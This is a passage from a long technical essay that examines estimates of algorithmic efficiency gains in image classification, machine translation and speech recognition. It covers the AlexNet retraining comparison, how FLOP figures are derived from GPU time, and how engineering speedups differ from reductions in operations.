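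VGG-11 needed more compute than AlexNet at every accuracy they both reached, but it kept improving after AlexNet had levelled off. By the fixed-target measure, VGG-11 is worse than AlexNet, with a gain of 0.7. For someone who needs 85% accuracy, VGG-11 is the better network because AlexNet never reaches it.

Each curve comes from a single training run of one network, at one size and with one learning-rate schedule. A smaller version of the same design may do better on a small budget. For example, ResNet-18, which has fewer layers than ResNet-50, reached AlexNet's level with 17% less compute. Comparing two families of networks would require training each at many sizes and taking the best result at every budget.

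### How much the figure depends on the set-up

The learning-rate schedule strongly affected measured efficiency. PyTorch's standard schedule holds the rate constant for 30 epochs and then cuts it tenfold. Many of the later networks trained on this schedule reached the target at exactly epoch 31, just after the cut. Hernandez and Brown replaced the steps with a smooth decline, which hardly affected the networks' final accuracy but often multiplied their measured efficiency by two to four. AlexNet kept its original steps, so the change raised measured efficiency only for the later networks.

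The measured gain also depends on how long AlexNet was trained. It reached 78.8% after 62 epochs, shortly after its second cut in learning rate, and the remaining 28 epochs added only 0.3 percentage points. If its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. This happens because the method compares the flat end of AlexNet's training curve with the steep beginning of the newer networks' curves, so a small change in the target accuracy changes AlexNet's compute a lot and theirs very little. Hernandez and Brown also counted whole epochs, which is imprecise on the steep part of a curve. One more epoch for EfficientNet-B0 would have lowered its gain from 44-fold to 36-fold.

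Other choices make the gain look too small. Developers tune networks for their final accuracy, but the target here was AlexNet's final accuracy, which the newer networks reached in the first few epochs, while the learning rate was still high. A short run designed to stop at that point would probably have needed less compute. Many of the newer networks were also larger than the target required. When Hernandez and Brown made ResNet-50 shallower and narrower and fed it smaller images, it reached AlexNet's accuracy with 2.1 times less compute. The modern version of AlexNet also seems to have started from better initial parameter values than the original, which would make the old network look more efficient than it was.

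Erdil and Besiroglu add that comparing re-implementations can miss improvements in software libraries, because the re-implementations run on modern ones. That matters less here, because faster software doesn't usually change a FLOP count.

These errors are mostly factors of two or so, and they point in both directions. They affect the doubling time less than the gain, because the doubling time depends on the gain's logarithm. Calculated from the end points, the doubling time over seven years is 15 months for a 44-fold gain and 17 months for a 30-fold gain. It ranges from about 19 months for a 20-fold gain to 13 months for a 100-fold gain. For this target, we can safely say that efficiency doubled every one to two years, but the 44-fold figure is only approximate.

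### The same test at a higher accuracy

In what they call a shallow investigation, Hernandez and Brown repeated the comparison at ResNet-50's top-5 accuracy of 92.9% to see whether the rate of progress depended on the accuracy target. EfficientNet-B1, a slightly larger version of B0, reached that accuracy in 71 epochs. They report a tenfold efficiency gain over four years and a doubling time of 17 months, close to the 16 months for AlexNet's accuracy.

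The two figures don't agree. A tenfold gain over four years implies a doubling time of about 14 months, whereas 17 months corresponds to a sevenfold gain. Sevenfold is probably right. A table in *Compounding the Performance Improvements of Assembled Techniques in a Convolutional Neural Network* (2020) lists EfficientNet-B1 at 0.70 billion FLOP per image, so training it for 71 epochs takes about a seventh of the compute of 90 epochs of ResNet-50. Hernandez and Brown give a factor of ten for running a trained EfficientNet-B0 instead of ResNet-50, and the two numbers may have got mixed up. Either way, the rate is similar at both targets.

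Erdil and Besiroglu, whose tenfold range for the effect of the target seems to contradict this, worked from a statistical model fitted to published results. In that model, the compute needed for 60% top-1 accuracy (where only the network's first guess counts) halves every 7.7 months. At 84% the figure is 5.4 months, and at 88% it is 0.67 months. Most of the tenfold range therefore comes from the last step, to an accuracy slightly above what the best networks of the time had reached without extra data. At more ordinary targets the choice matters, but not by a factor of ten. (Their overall estimate for vision is a halving every nine months.)

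Evidence from other tasks is more limited. Hernandez and Brown found faster gains in translation, over a shorter period, and in two games. A year after AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero matched it at Go with about an eighth of the compute. OpenAI retrained its system for the video game Dota 2 from scratch a few months after the original and reached the same skill with a fifth of the compute. Both results are weak evidence about the pace of a whole field, because in each case one research group was refining its own recent work, and in Dota some of the original compute was needed only because the game changed during training.

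### What a count of operations leaves out

A 44-fold saving in operations doesn't mean an equal saving in time. The table in *Compounding the Performance Improvements* also lists measured speeds on a graphics processor. EfficientNet-B0 needs less than a tenth of ResNet-50's operations to classify an image, but it classified about 5% fewer images in the same time. That test timed trained networks, so it doesn't measure the slowdown in training, but it shows that a FLOP count can be a poor guide to speed when designs differ. Timed competitions such as DAWNBench measure training time and cost directly.

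EfficientNet-B0 owes its low count partly to a search aimed at exactly that number. According to *EfficientNet* (2019), a program tried many possible designs and scored each one by

accuracy × (FLOP / target FLOP)^(−0.07)

with a target of 400 million FLOP per image. Under this formula, a design with twice the operations had to be about 5% more accurate, in relative terms, to get the same score. The search itself used compute, and the 44-fold figure leaves that out because it covers only the final training run. On the other hand, Hernandez and Brown point out that some improvements make networks less sensitive to their settings, which saves developers failed runs. The measure ignores those savings too.

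The largest omission is the advance AlexNet itself made. No earlier system had matched its accuracy, so nobody can retrain one and count the FLOP it needed. OpenAI describes progress as having two stages: a new capability first takes a great deal of compute, and refinements then reduce the amount needed. Retraining to AlexNet's level measures only the second stage. Hernandez and Brown suspect that new capabilities are a bigger part of algorithmic progress than the later savings, and suggest they might represent a 100-fold gain or more. They support this with thought experiments, such as how much compute an early game-playing program would need to master Go, rather than measurements.

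### Which innovations produced the gain

Hernandez and Brown attribute the progress to sparsity, batch normalization, residual connections, architecture search and better choices of size. They ran a few ablations but relied mostly on indirect evidence, including claims by each network's developers, who have an incentive to stress what is new.

Batch normalization rescales the signals inside a network to a standard average and spread across each batch of images, which keeps training stable at much higher learning rates. For this method, Hernandez and Brown cite a 14-fold reduction in the compute needed to reach the accuracy of Inception, the design family that includes GoogLeNet. The developers of batch normalization had stated the saving in training steps, which is nearly the same as the saving in compute if the compute per step barely changes.

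Sparsity means leaving out many of the possible connections between the parts of a network, which saves operations. Hernandez and Brown credit it with at least the 4.3-fold gain of GoogLeNet, whose developers named sparsity as their main inspiration. But gains measured on different networks evidently can't simply be multiplied, because the 14-fold and 4.3-fold gains would give 60, more than double the 25-fold gain of ShuffleNet v2, which used both techniques.

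Hernandez and Brown tried removing batch normalization from a ShuffleNet and could not get the network to learn at all, though they suspected that more careful initial values would have helped. Taken literally, this result implies that batch normalization gives an infinite gain. Later designs had come to depend on it, so removing it from one of them does not measure the same thing as adding it to an older network.

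There is no separate estimate for residual connections, which add a block's input to its output so that signals can bypass the block. The 1.8-fold improvement credited to architecture search is the gap between ShuffleNet v2 and EfficientNet-B0, although these networks also differ in other ways.

### Modernizing a network from 1989

In 2022, the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a much older network, which Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits from postal codes. It had fewer than 10,000 parameters and was trained on 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. The original images seem to be lost, so Karpathy substituted shrunken images from a later collection of digits. The original run took three days on a workstation, and his took about 90 seconds on a laptop. His version misclassified 4.09% of the test images, compared with 5.00% in 1989.

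He then introduced modern techniques one after another:

| Change | Passes through the data | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 network | 23 | 4.09% |
| Modern loss function for classification | 23 | 4.38% |
| AdamW optimizer | 23 | 3.59% |
| Training images shifted by up to one pixel | 60 | 2.19% |
| Dropout and simpler activation functions | 80 | 1.59% |

Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, which reduces overfitting. In all, the errors fell by about 60%, from 82 to 32 out of 2,007 test images. With so few errors, the smaller improvements are uncertain, but the total improvement is too large to be due to chance.

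This result needed no additional data, but it did need more training compute, because 80 passes take about three and a half times as much as 23. Erdil and Besiroglu describe it as needing no more of either. Karpathy had found that extra passes alone did little for the original recipe, so the old method could not have matched the improvement with a longer run. For a network of this size, the compute-equivalent gain may therefore have no finite value.

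With 50,000 training images and 100 passes, the old recipe's error fell to 2.74%. The modern recipe reached 1.59% with only the original 7,291 images, so its data-equivalent gain is more than about sevenfold.

Karpathy also tried a tiny vision Transformer, which treats patches of an image as a sequence, but it couldn't match the old convolutional design at roughly the same size and number of operations. He judged that batch normalization and residual connections matter only in much larger networks. His 60% therefore covers only the innovations that work at the scale of 1989, not the scale-dependent ones that a researcher of that time couldn't have used. For language models, Gundlach and colleagues later attributed most of the measured gain to scale-dependent innovations.

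### Retraining studies since 2020

Nobody seems to have extended the AlexNet comparison to the image classifiers of the 2020s with the same method. In the closest large vision study, *Which Transformer to Favor* (2023, later expanded to include designs from 2024), Nauen, Palacio and colleagues trained more than 45 networks on one pipeline. Most were Transformers that their developers claimed were more efficient than the original vision Transformer of 2020. Each network was trained for 90 epochs on a larger version of ImageNet and then for 50 on the standard version.

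Nauen and colleagues looked for networks that no rival beat on both accuracy and a given measure of efficiency. They did not set a target level or calculate a doubling time. The plain vision Transformer remained in that group for three of the four efficiency measures, and fell out only for the memory needed to run a trained network. This is probably largely because its training had improved. A small vision Transformer that had scored 79.8% in an earlier paper scored 82.5% on their pipeline, although the extra images also contributed. When a new design beats an old one in its own paper, part of the gain may come from a better training recipe, and anyone comparing published accuracies would count that part as progress in architecture.

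They also found that, across their networks, FLOP counts had a correlation of 0.72 with training time, measured in the second stage, but only 0.48 with the time to run a trained network.

Cortes, Juiz and Bermejo (2026) ran the newest comparison, which is smaller. In *Energy Variation in Training Modern Computer Vision Architectures*, they trained seven networks for 40 epochs each and measured the electricity used. Two EfficientNets offered the best balance of accuracy and energy, at about half a kilowatt-hour per run, while the vision Transformers used the most energy relative to their size and were the least accurate. But the ranking could easily reverse at full scale, because all the networks trained for the same number of epochs on only 10,000 images, less than 1% of ImageNet, and Transformers tend to need a lot of data.

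## Translation speedups calculated from published training costs

Hernandez and Brown also estimated progress in translation, but without retraining anything. They took training compute and BLEU scores that others had already published, and worked out how early in its training run a newer system matched an older one's final score. If the older system used compute C_old, and the newer one reached the same score after a fraction f of a run that cost C_new, then

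gain = C_old / (f × C_new)

Papers rarely report f, because it is a point on the training curve. Niki Parmar, one of the Transformer's developers, supplied the value for these calculations.

### The 61-fold and 9-fold gains

Both calculations use English-to-French translation and the test set from the 2014 WMT competition. One starts from Seq2Seq, Google's 2014 system, in which one LSTM condensed the source sentence into a list of 8,000 numbers and a second LSTM generated the translation from them. The other starts from GNMT, Google's 2016 system, which used deeper LSTMs and attention. Both end with the Transformer, which its developers trained in two sizes, base and big.

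| | Seq2Seq to Transformer | GNMT to Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU score to match | 34.8 | 39.92 |
| Older system's compute (FLOP) | 4.0 × 10^19 | 1.4 × 10^20 |
| Transformer's full run (FLOP) | 3.3 × 10^18 (base) | 2.3 × 10^19 (big) |
| Share of the run needed | 20% | 68% |
| Gain | 61 | 9 |
| Period | 3 years | 1 year |
| Doubling time | 6 months | 4 months |

The arithmetic is

4.0 × 10^19 / (0.20 × 3.3 × 10^18) = 61

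1.4 × 10^20 / (0.68 × 2.3 × 10^19) = 9

The scores come from OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions*, a public list of such results. In their appendix, Hernandez and Brown attribute the 68% to the base model reaching Seq2Seq's level, which must be a mistake. The base model finished at 38.1 BLEU, so only the big model can have matched GNMT.

These doubling times are much shorter than the 16 months for image classification, but they cover short periods and depend on how the gaps between papers are rounded. The Seq2Seq paper appeared in September 2014, GNMT in September 2016 and the Transformer in June 2017. Using the actual nine-month gap between GNMT and the Transformer reduces the second doubling time from four months to less than three. A rate measured over one year of fast progress also does not extend to longer periods. Doubling every four months would give a 512-fold gain in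 three years, far more than the 61-fold gain that Hernandez and Brown calculated.

The selection also favours fast progress. Hernandez and Brown looked for tasks on which people agreed progress had been large and for which enough information was public. Their two translation results are hardly independent, because both end with the same system, one of the most successful designs in the field.

### How GPU time becomes a FLOP figure

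The compute figures for GNMT and the Transformer come from a table by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the Transformer. They didn't count operations. They multiplied training time by the number of GPUs and by the speed they thought each type of chip could sustain. The base model trained for 12 hours on eight P100 chips, at an assumed 9.5 trillion operations per second each:

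12 × 3,600 seconds × 8 × 9.5 × 10^12 = 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP

Part of their table, with scores for English to German and English to French, looks like this:

| System | BLEU, German | BLEU, French | FLOP, German | FLOP, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 24.6 | 39.92 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 1.4 × 10^20 |
| ConvS2S (convolutional) | 25.16 | 40.46 | 9.6 × 10^18 | 1.5 × 10^20 |
| GNMT, several models combined | 26.30 | 41.16 | 1.8 × 10^20 | 1.1 × 10^21 |
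| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10^18 | 3.3 × 10^18 |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 2.3 × 10^19 |

The Seq2Seq figure comes from a different source, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) reported about ten days of training on eight GPUs. OpenAI multiplied that GPU time by the chips' rated speed and by an assumed utilization of 33%, meaning that training ran at a third of the chips' theoretical top speed. This gives 8.1 × 10^18 FLOP per model. The speedup calculation uses 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP, the total for five models. OpenAI intended its estimate to be accurate only to within a factor of two or three.

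The two sides of the 61-fold ratio therefore rest on different assumptions about utilization. OpenAI's figure for the Transformer is a third of Vaswani and colleagues' figure for the big model, so Vaswani and colleagues seem to have applied little or no utilization discount to the P100. With one-third utilization on both sides, the gain would be about 180-fold.

Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models and their training compute, prefers to count operations where it can, because estimates from GPU time depend on a guess about utilization. Both papers contain enough detail for a rough count. A usual shortcut takes six operations per parameter for every token: a multiplication and an addition to compute the output, and about twice as many to work out the adjustments. The base Transformer has 65 million parameters and trained for 100,000 steps on about 25,000 tokens in each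 language per step. Each parameter handles only one of the two languages, so

6 × 65 million × 100,000 × 25,000 ≈ 1.0 × 10^18 FLOP

This is less than a third of the published figure, but the Seq2Seq figure also shrinks. OpenAI checked its estimate with a count that assumed 380 million multiplications per word, about one for each of the model's 384 million parameters. However, 240 million of those parameters are in tables that list a set of numbers for each word, which the computer looks up without multiplying. Each word also passes through only one of the two LSTMs. With both corrections, training each model took about 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP and training all five took 1.1 × 10^19, so the gain is roughly 55-fold.

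The figure of 61 is probably reasonable, but partly by luck, since both of its inputs look more than three times too high. The doubling time changes little with the size of the gain. Over three years, it is about five months for a 180-fold gain and just over six months for a 55-fold gain.

The 9-fold gain is harder to check. The same shortcut puts the big Transformer at 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP, less than half the published figure, which would raise the gain to about 21. But the published figures for both the Transformer and GNMT assume a chip speed, and if both models' chips fell short of it by the same proportion, the corrections would cancel out. OpenAI gives GNMT's training time as nine days on 96 K80 chips, which, at the speed Vaswani and colleagues assumed for that chip, would be about 50% more compute than their table shows.

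### Ensembles, scoring scripts and data

Seq2Seq's 34.8 BLEU came from an ensemble of five separately trained models, whose predictions are combined to choose each word. A single model scored 30.59. The Transformer must have passed 30.59 before it reached 34.8, so the published figures imply a speedup of at least 12-fold over a single LSTM. The exact speedup is unknown because nobody has published when in training the Transformer passed 30.59.

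For GNMT, Hernandez and Brown used the single model instead. If they had used the ensemble, the big Transformer's gain would have been at least 48-fold, because it beat the ensemble's BLEU score of 41.16 with 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP. This assumes the big Transformer scored 41.8, as the Transformer paper's table reports, but one passage in the text gives 41.0. On English to German, the base Transformer also beat the GNMT ensemble, with less than a fiftieth of the compute. An ensemble takes much more compute to gain a point or two of BLEU, so including one makes the old method look very inefficient.

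BLEU scores vary with the program that calculates them. Sutskever and colleagues scored the best system from the 2014 competition at 37.0, while the official site listed the same translations at 35.8. A gap of that size can correspond to a large difference in compute. According to *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2017), ConvS2S scored 39.41 on English to French after two weeks on eight GPUs. If these were M40s running at the speed Vaswani and colleagues assumed for that chip, the run took 5.8 × 10^19 FLOP. The later score of 40.46 took 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP, 2.6 times as much compute for about one more point.

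The training data also differed, because OpenAI's list restricts image classifiers to ImageNet but places no limits on translation data. Sutskever and colleagues used a cleaned selection of 12 million sentence pairs, while Vaswani and colleagues used all 36 million. This difference probably matters less than it seems to, because the Transformer needed far fewer examples, though nearly all of them were new to it. In the first fifth of its run, the base Transformer processed about 500 million French tokens, which is at most about 17 million sentence pairs if their average length matched that of the selection. Each LSTM went through its 12 million pairs seven and a half times, for a total of about 90 million.

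### Why a Transformer trains faster

An LSTM processes a sentence one word at a time, while a Transformer processes all the words at once. During training, the Transformer also predicts every word of the translation at once, because the correct translation is already known and a mask hides the later words from each prediction. When the trained system translates a new sentence, it still has to write one word at a time.

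Processing positions in parallel reduces training time but not the number of operations. Vaswani and colleagues give the number of operations as proportional to n²d for attention and nd² for a recurrent layer, where n is the length of the sentence and d is the width of the layer (how many numbers represent each word). With n = 50 and d = 1,000, that is 2.5 million for attention and 50 million for a recurrent layer, ignoring constant factors. But a Transformer layer also multiplies each word's numbers by several large matrices, which takes about 12d² multiplications per word in the encoder, the part that reads the source sentence. An LSTM layer in Seq2Seq takes about 8d² per word. At equal width, a Transformer layer therefore needs more operations than an LSTM layer, so the reduction in FLOP must come from smaller networks or from learning more from each example.

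One reason the Transformer might learn more is that attention connects any two positions directly, whereas in an LSTM information has to pass through every step between them. An experiment with Seq2Seq supports the idea that this distance matters. Sutskever and colleagues fed in the source sentences backwards, which put the first words of the source close to the first words of the translation. This raised a single model's score from 25.9 to 30.6 BLEU without requiring extra operations.

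The saving in time is easier to measure. *The Best of Both Worlds* (Chen, Firat and colleagues, 2018) compared the big Transformer with RNMT+, a recurrent network of nearly the same size. RNMT+ needed 10% fewer operations per sentence pair (28.1 billion against 31.2 billion, before the training adjustments), but each GPU processed 30 pairs a second, compared with 50 for the Transformer. The Transformer therefore performed about 1.8 times as many operations per second on the same type of chip.

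### Recurrent networks with the newer training techniques

Chen and colleagues built RNMT+ to find out how much of the Transformer's advantage came from its design and how much from the techniques introduced alongside it. They were well placed to make a fair comparison, since their team included people who had worked on GNMT and others who had worked on the Transformer. They started from GNMT and added:

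- attention with several "heads", which can each focus on different words
- layer normalization, which keeps the signals inside the network on a steady scale
- label smoothing, which discourages the network from being too certain of one word
- synchronous training, in which all GPUs finish a batch before the parameters change
- a warm-up phase for the learning rate.

They also made every layer of the encoder read the sentence in both directions. GNMT had done this in only one layer.

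RNMT+, a recurrent network, closed the whole gap in quality between GNMT and the big Transformer. On English to French, GNMT had scored 38.95 without its final refinement stage, the big Transformer scored 40.73 and RNMT+ scored 41.00. On English to German, the scores were 24.67, 27.94 and 28.49. RNMT+ leads the Transformer by only a small margin, so it is safer to call the two equal.

| English to French | BLEU | Epochs | Compute relative to big Transformer | GPU-hours |
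|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvS2S | 39.49 | 62.2 | 3.8 | 14,016 |
| Transformer, base | 39.43 | 20.7 | 0.5 | 1,440 |
| Transformer, big | 40.73 | 8.3 | 1 | 1,920 |
| RNMT+ | 41.00 | 8.5 | 0.92 | 3,840 |

Relative compute here is epochs multiplied by operations per sentence pair. By that measure, RNMT+ used slightly less compute than the big Transformer, but it took twice the GPU time. Chen and colleagues kept the training time at five days by using 32 GPUs instead of 16. At this level of quality, the Transformer therefore saved GPU time and money but not FLOP. The comparison doesn't cover smaller budgets, because nobody trained a small RNMT+ to match the base Transformer.

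FLOP figures derived from GPU time also overstate the operations used by a network that leaves the chips partly idle. For RNMT+, the method of Vaswani and colleagues gives 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP, about the same as for GNMT. Counting operations, assuming every sentence is 50 tokens long, gives 2.6 × 10^19, a fifth as much. Some of the 9-fold gain over GNMT may therefore be a saving in GPU time rather than in operations.

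Chen and colleagues then removed techniques one at a time. Without synchronous training, RNMT+ lost 1.3 points on English to French, nearly two-thirds of its lead over GNMT. It lost 0.7 without label smoothing and 0.6 with a single attention head. The big Transformer lost 0.2 without label smoothing and 0.9 with a single attention head, and it became unstable without synchronous training. Neither network trained stably without layer normalization, so the experiment could not measure that technique's contribution.

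Not all of this counts as better training of an old design, because attention with several heads is part of the Transformer's design. Chen and colleagues also swapped parts between the two networks. A Transformer encoder with a recurrent decoder, the part that produces the translation, scored 41.12, while the reverse combination scored 39.92. The Transformer was better at encoding the source sentence, and the recurrent network was at least as good at producing the translation.

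### A fivefold speedup with the same network

Better use of the hardware can also speed up Transformer training without changing the network's design. In *Scaling Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Ott and colleagues trained Transformers nearly five times faster on a single machine with eight GPUs by using 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, much larger batches and a retuned learning rate. Lower precision makes each operation faster but doesn't reduce the number of operations. Larger batches give the GPUs more work between updates but mean fewer updates per epoch, so a network may need more epochs to reach the same score. Most of this speedup therefore wouldn't appear in a count of FLOP, which could even increase.

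"Scaling Neural Machine Translation" reports matching the English-to-German accuracy of Vaswani and colleagues in under five hours on eight GPUs. The original big model took three and a half days on the same number, so the total speedup was about 17-fold. Newer chips and software presumably account for much of the speedup beyond the fivefold gain. Estimating FLOP from training time at a fixed speed per chip would therefore give the false result that the number of operations had fallen 17-fold.

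With 128 GPUs, Ott and colleagues reached a higher score, 29.3 BLEU, in 85 minutes. That run used 181 GPU-hours, more than four times as many as the five-hour run, which used at most 40.

The number of GPUs can also affect the quality of the result, because it often determines the batch size. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, cites a case where a Transformer trained on the equivalent of 16 GPUs scored two BLEU points more than one trained on a single GPU. Published costs are therefore hard to reproduce on different equipment. According to *Tensorized Self-Attention* (2018), an outside attempt to reproduce the base Transformer on English to German took 250,000 steps to reach 27.76 BLEU, whereas Vaswani and colleagues reported 27.3 after 100,000. The higher score may explain some of the extra steps, but a developer's published cost probably reflects a run that went well.

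### Language models as translators

General language models can now also translate. Most of them are Transformers with only a decoder, which handles both source and output, whereas the translation systems of 2017 had an encoder for the source and a decoder for the output. *Block-Based Double Decoders* (2026) gives formulas for the training FLOP of each design. For inputs of 2,048 tokens and outputs of 256, an encoder-decoder takes 21% fewer operations than a decoder-only model, because fewer tokens pass through its decoder. The calculation is for general language modelling, not translation, but it suggests that the choice between these designs changes the training compute per example by much less than the gains measured between 2014 and 2017.

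Not all comparisons of translation models include training cost. *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) compares general models such as Llama 3 8B with dedicated translation models by size, memory use and translation speed. It proposes a hybrid called LaMaTE, which uses a language model to process the source text and a small decoder to generate the translation. LaMaTE uses about a quarter as much working memory per token as Llama 3 8B, but it has 8.5 billion parameters, 11 times as many as the smallest dedicated model in the comparison.

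Calculating a training speedup for such a system would require deciding how much of the language model's original training compute to attribute to translation, since that training also served many other tasks. Counting all of it would make the hybrid look far less efficient than a Transformer from 2017, while counting only the later training on translations could make it look much more efficient than it is.

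## Speech-recognition speedups reported by developers

Developers of speech recognition systems have also reported large training speedups, but mostly in wall-clock time rather than FLOP. The main example is Baidu's *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015), which came out one year after Deep Speech. It reported that Baidu's new training system was seven times faster than the previous one, which cut experiments from weeks to days. (Dario Amodei is one of the three researchers Open Philanthropy had interviewed that spring.) Most of this speedup came from engineering, although the paper also contains some useful comparisons of training methods.

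### Where the sevenfold speedup came from

Amodei and colleagues give the sevenfold figure only in the abstract of their 2015 paper and don't break it down, but the paper does describe several improvements separately, with timings. The abstract of the 2016 conference version of *Deep Speech 2* still mentions that experiments that took weeks now take days, but it omits the sevenfold figure.

Parallel training is the most obvious source of speedup. Each GPU processes part of each batch and calculates how the parameters should change, and the GPUs add up their results before updating the parameters. Amodei and colleagues estimated that one model would take three to six weeks to train on a single GPU. Training it on 8 or 16 GPUs took three to five days. Dividing three to six weeks by eight gives 2.6 to 5.3 days, so eight GPUs running with almost no loss of efficiency would explain the whole reduction,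 and total GPU time would stay about the same.

Using several GPUs can't fully explain the sevenfold figure, because the older system also used them. Hannun and colleagues typically processed two or four batches in parallel, and could also split each recording in half between two GPUs.

Communication between GPUs was another bottleneck. Amodei and colleagues wrote their own program for all-reduce, the step that adds up each GPU's results. On eight GPUs, it cut the time for this step from 13.6 hours per epoch to 41 minutes. They report that full training runs were 2.5 times faster than with OpenMPI, a standard communication library.

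They also moved the loss calculation from the CPU to the GPU. The loss function, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), allows training on transcripts that don't show when each letter was spoken. At every time step, the network outputs a probability for each letter and for a "blank". CTC adds up the probabilities of all the ways of aligning the correct transcript with the recording, and training raises that total.

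The GPU version of CTC was 29 times faster for English, but it reduced overall training time by only 10–20%, because other calculations took most of the time. *Aligner-Encoders* (2025) reports a tenfold speedup in the part of a speech model that produces the text, from 290 to 29 milliseconds per training step. But the rest of the network took another 560 milliseconds in both cases, so the whole step was only about 1.4 times faster.

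These factors can't simply be multiplied to reach seven. The 2.5-fold gain, for example, is relative to OpenMPI, and Amodei and colleagues don't say whether the older system used it. By the end of this work, their GPUs ran at about half their theoretical top speed, so better software could at most have roughly doubled the speed of the same calculation on the same chips.

### Engineering speedups and algorithmic speedups

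Parallel training, faster communication and the GPU version of CTC save time and sometimes money, but they don't reduce the number of FLOPs. A slower system would have performed the same operations and ended up with the same network, apart from rounding errors and the effect of any change in batch size. Training required more operations overall, because the new networks needed nearly eight times as many per example as those in Deep Speech.

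One of the changes that sped up training did reduce the number of operations. The network reads a recording as a series of short slices, and a longer stride between slices means fewer steps to calculate. Amodei and colleagues say that long strides reduced the computation per example by a factor of three. Long strides are harder to use in English because people speak about 14 letters a second and the network can write only one symbol per step. Doubling the stride from two to four halved the number of steps but raised the word error rate from 9.5% to 11.9%. Letting the network write pairs of letters as single symbols lowered the error rate at a stride of four to 9.9%.

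| Change in Deep Speech 2 | Reported effect | Effect in a FLOP count |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or 16 GPUs instead of one | 3–5 days instead of 3–6 weeks | None |
| Faster communication | Training 2.5 times faster | None |
| CTC on the GPU | 10–20% less training time | None |
| Longer strides | A third of the computation per example | Fewer operations |
| Batch normalization, seven recurrent layers | 12% fewer errors | Fewer errors for nearly the same operations |
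| Short recordings first | 3–9% fewer errors | Fewer errors for the same operations |

The reviewers for ICML, the machine-learning conference that published the shorter version, also saw the paper mainly as engineering. One wrote that its novelty came "through scaling up and implementation rather than any methodological advance". Another complained that researchers had already tried most of the techniques, including batch normalization. This is fair criticism of the paper's originality, but getting a known technique to work in a larger system can still bring algorithmic progress.

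### Batch normalization in recurrent networks

Batch normalization had already improved image classifiers, but it wasn't obvious how to use it in a recurrent network, where signals travel forward in time as well as up through the layers. Amodei and colleagues succeeded with a version other researchers had proposed, which normalizes only the signals coming from the layer below and calculates their average and spread over all the time steps in a batch. They found that normalizing each time step separately didn't help.

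They trained networks with different numbers of recurrent layers, with and without this technique. Each had 38 million parameters, so the deeper networks had narrower layers. The error rates are for a development set of 2,048 recordings, mostly of people reading aloud, that the networks did not train on.

| Recurrent layers | Total layers | WER without normalization | WER with normalization | Relative change |
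|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 13.55% | 14.40% | +6% |
| 3 | 5 | 11.61% | 10.56% | −9% |
| 5 | 7 | 10.77% | 9.78% | −9% |
| 7 | 9 | 10.83% | 9.52% | −12% |

Normalization hurt the shallowest network and helped the deepest one most. Without it, going from five recurrent layers to seven brought no improvement. Normalization also cut the deepest network's errors on the training recordings by 12%, which suggests that it mainly helped the network learn its training data and did little to reduce overfitting.

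The training curves follow the same pattern. Amodei and colleagues plotted the CTC loss against the number of training steps for networks with one and seven recurrent layers. Normalization made the loss fall faster in the deep network and more slowly in the shallow one. The same plot on the Silicon Valley AI Lab's *Deep Speech 2* poster covers about 300,000 steps. Because normalization adds few operations to each step, comparing the networks at equal steps is close to comparing them at equal compute. But the paper doesn't report how many steps the normalized network needed to match the unnormalized network's final loss, which is needed to calculate a compute-equivalent gain.

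### Short recordings first

The other experiment changed only the order of the training examples. The training program presented the recordings from shortest to longest in the first epoch and in random order after that, a method Amodei and colleagues called SortaGrad. Long recordings tend to produce larger adjustments to the parameters, which can make a recurrent network unstable early in training.

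In the network with seven recurrent layers, SortaGrad lowered the word error rate from 11.96% to 10.83% without batch normalization, a relative reduction of 9%. With normalization, the error rate fell only from 9.78% to 9.52%, or 3%. The two techniques partly solve the same problem, so the measured gain from each depends on which is added first. Normalization lowers the error rate by 18% if it is added first and by 12% if it is added after SortaGrad.

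Together, batch normalization and SortaGrad reduced errors by 20% while adding almost no operations. Amodei and colleagues also found that ten times as much training data reduced errors by about 40%. At that rate, the 20% reduction is equivalent to using about 2.8 times as much data. This conversion is rough because the data experiment used a larger network and the paper doesn't report repeated runs, which would show how much the error rates vary by chance. SortaGrad's 3% effect in the normalized network could easily be noise.

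The complete Deep Speech 2 network made 43% fewer errors than a network of the older design on an internal Baidu test. But it also had 100 million parameters instead of 38 million and needed far more compute, so the improvement isn't a measure of algorithmic progress.

### How faster experiments lead to better algorithms

Engineering speedups can still contribute to algorithmic progress indirectly. Cutting a training run from four weeks to four days lets a research group do 91 consecutive runs a year instead of 13, and the result of each run can guide the next. Amodei and colleagues give this faster iteration as a main reason for building the faster system. They also synchronized their GPUs at every step, partly to make runs reproducible. An unexpected change in the results then often pointed to a serious bug.

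The benefit depends on how the time was saved. Spreading each run over eight GPUs gives a group with eight GPUs each result sooner, but it doesn't let them do more runs in a year, since they could have trained eight models side by side instead. Faster communication and a faster CTC calculation free up GPU time, so they also increase the number of experiments the group can run.

Faster training also makes it practical to test ideas on large networks, where the results can differ from those on small ones. Amodei and colleagues compared simple recurrent layers with gated recurrent units (GRUs), which are similar to LSTMs. At 38 million parameters, the GRU networks had lower error rates at every depth. At 100 million, the simple network had a slightly lower error rate, 7.73% against 7.78%, and trained faster. The two large networks also had different numbers of layers, so this wasn't a clean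 comparison. A group that could run only the small experiments might have chosen the slower design for its final system.

A FLOP count misses all of this because it covers only the final training run. If faster experiments lead to the discovery of a more efficient algorithm, the saving appears in a later system's FLOP count as if it came from the algorithm alone. Amodei and colleagues don't estimate how much of their improvement in accuracy came from faster experiments, which would be hard to do because nobody knows what they would have found with the slower system.

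### LSTMs and Transformers at different scales

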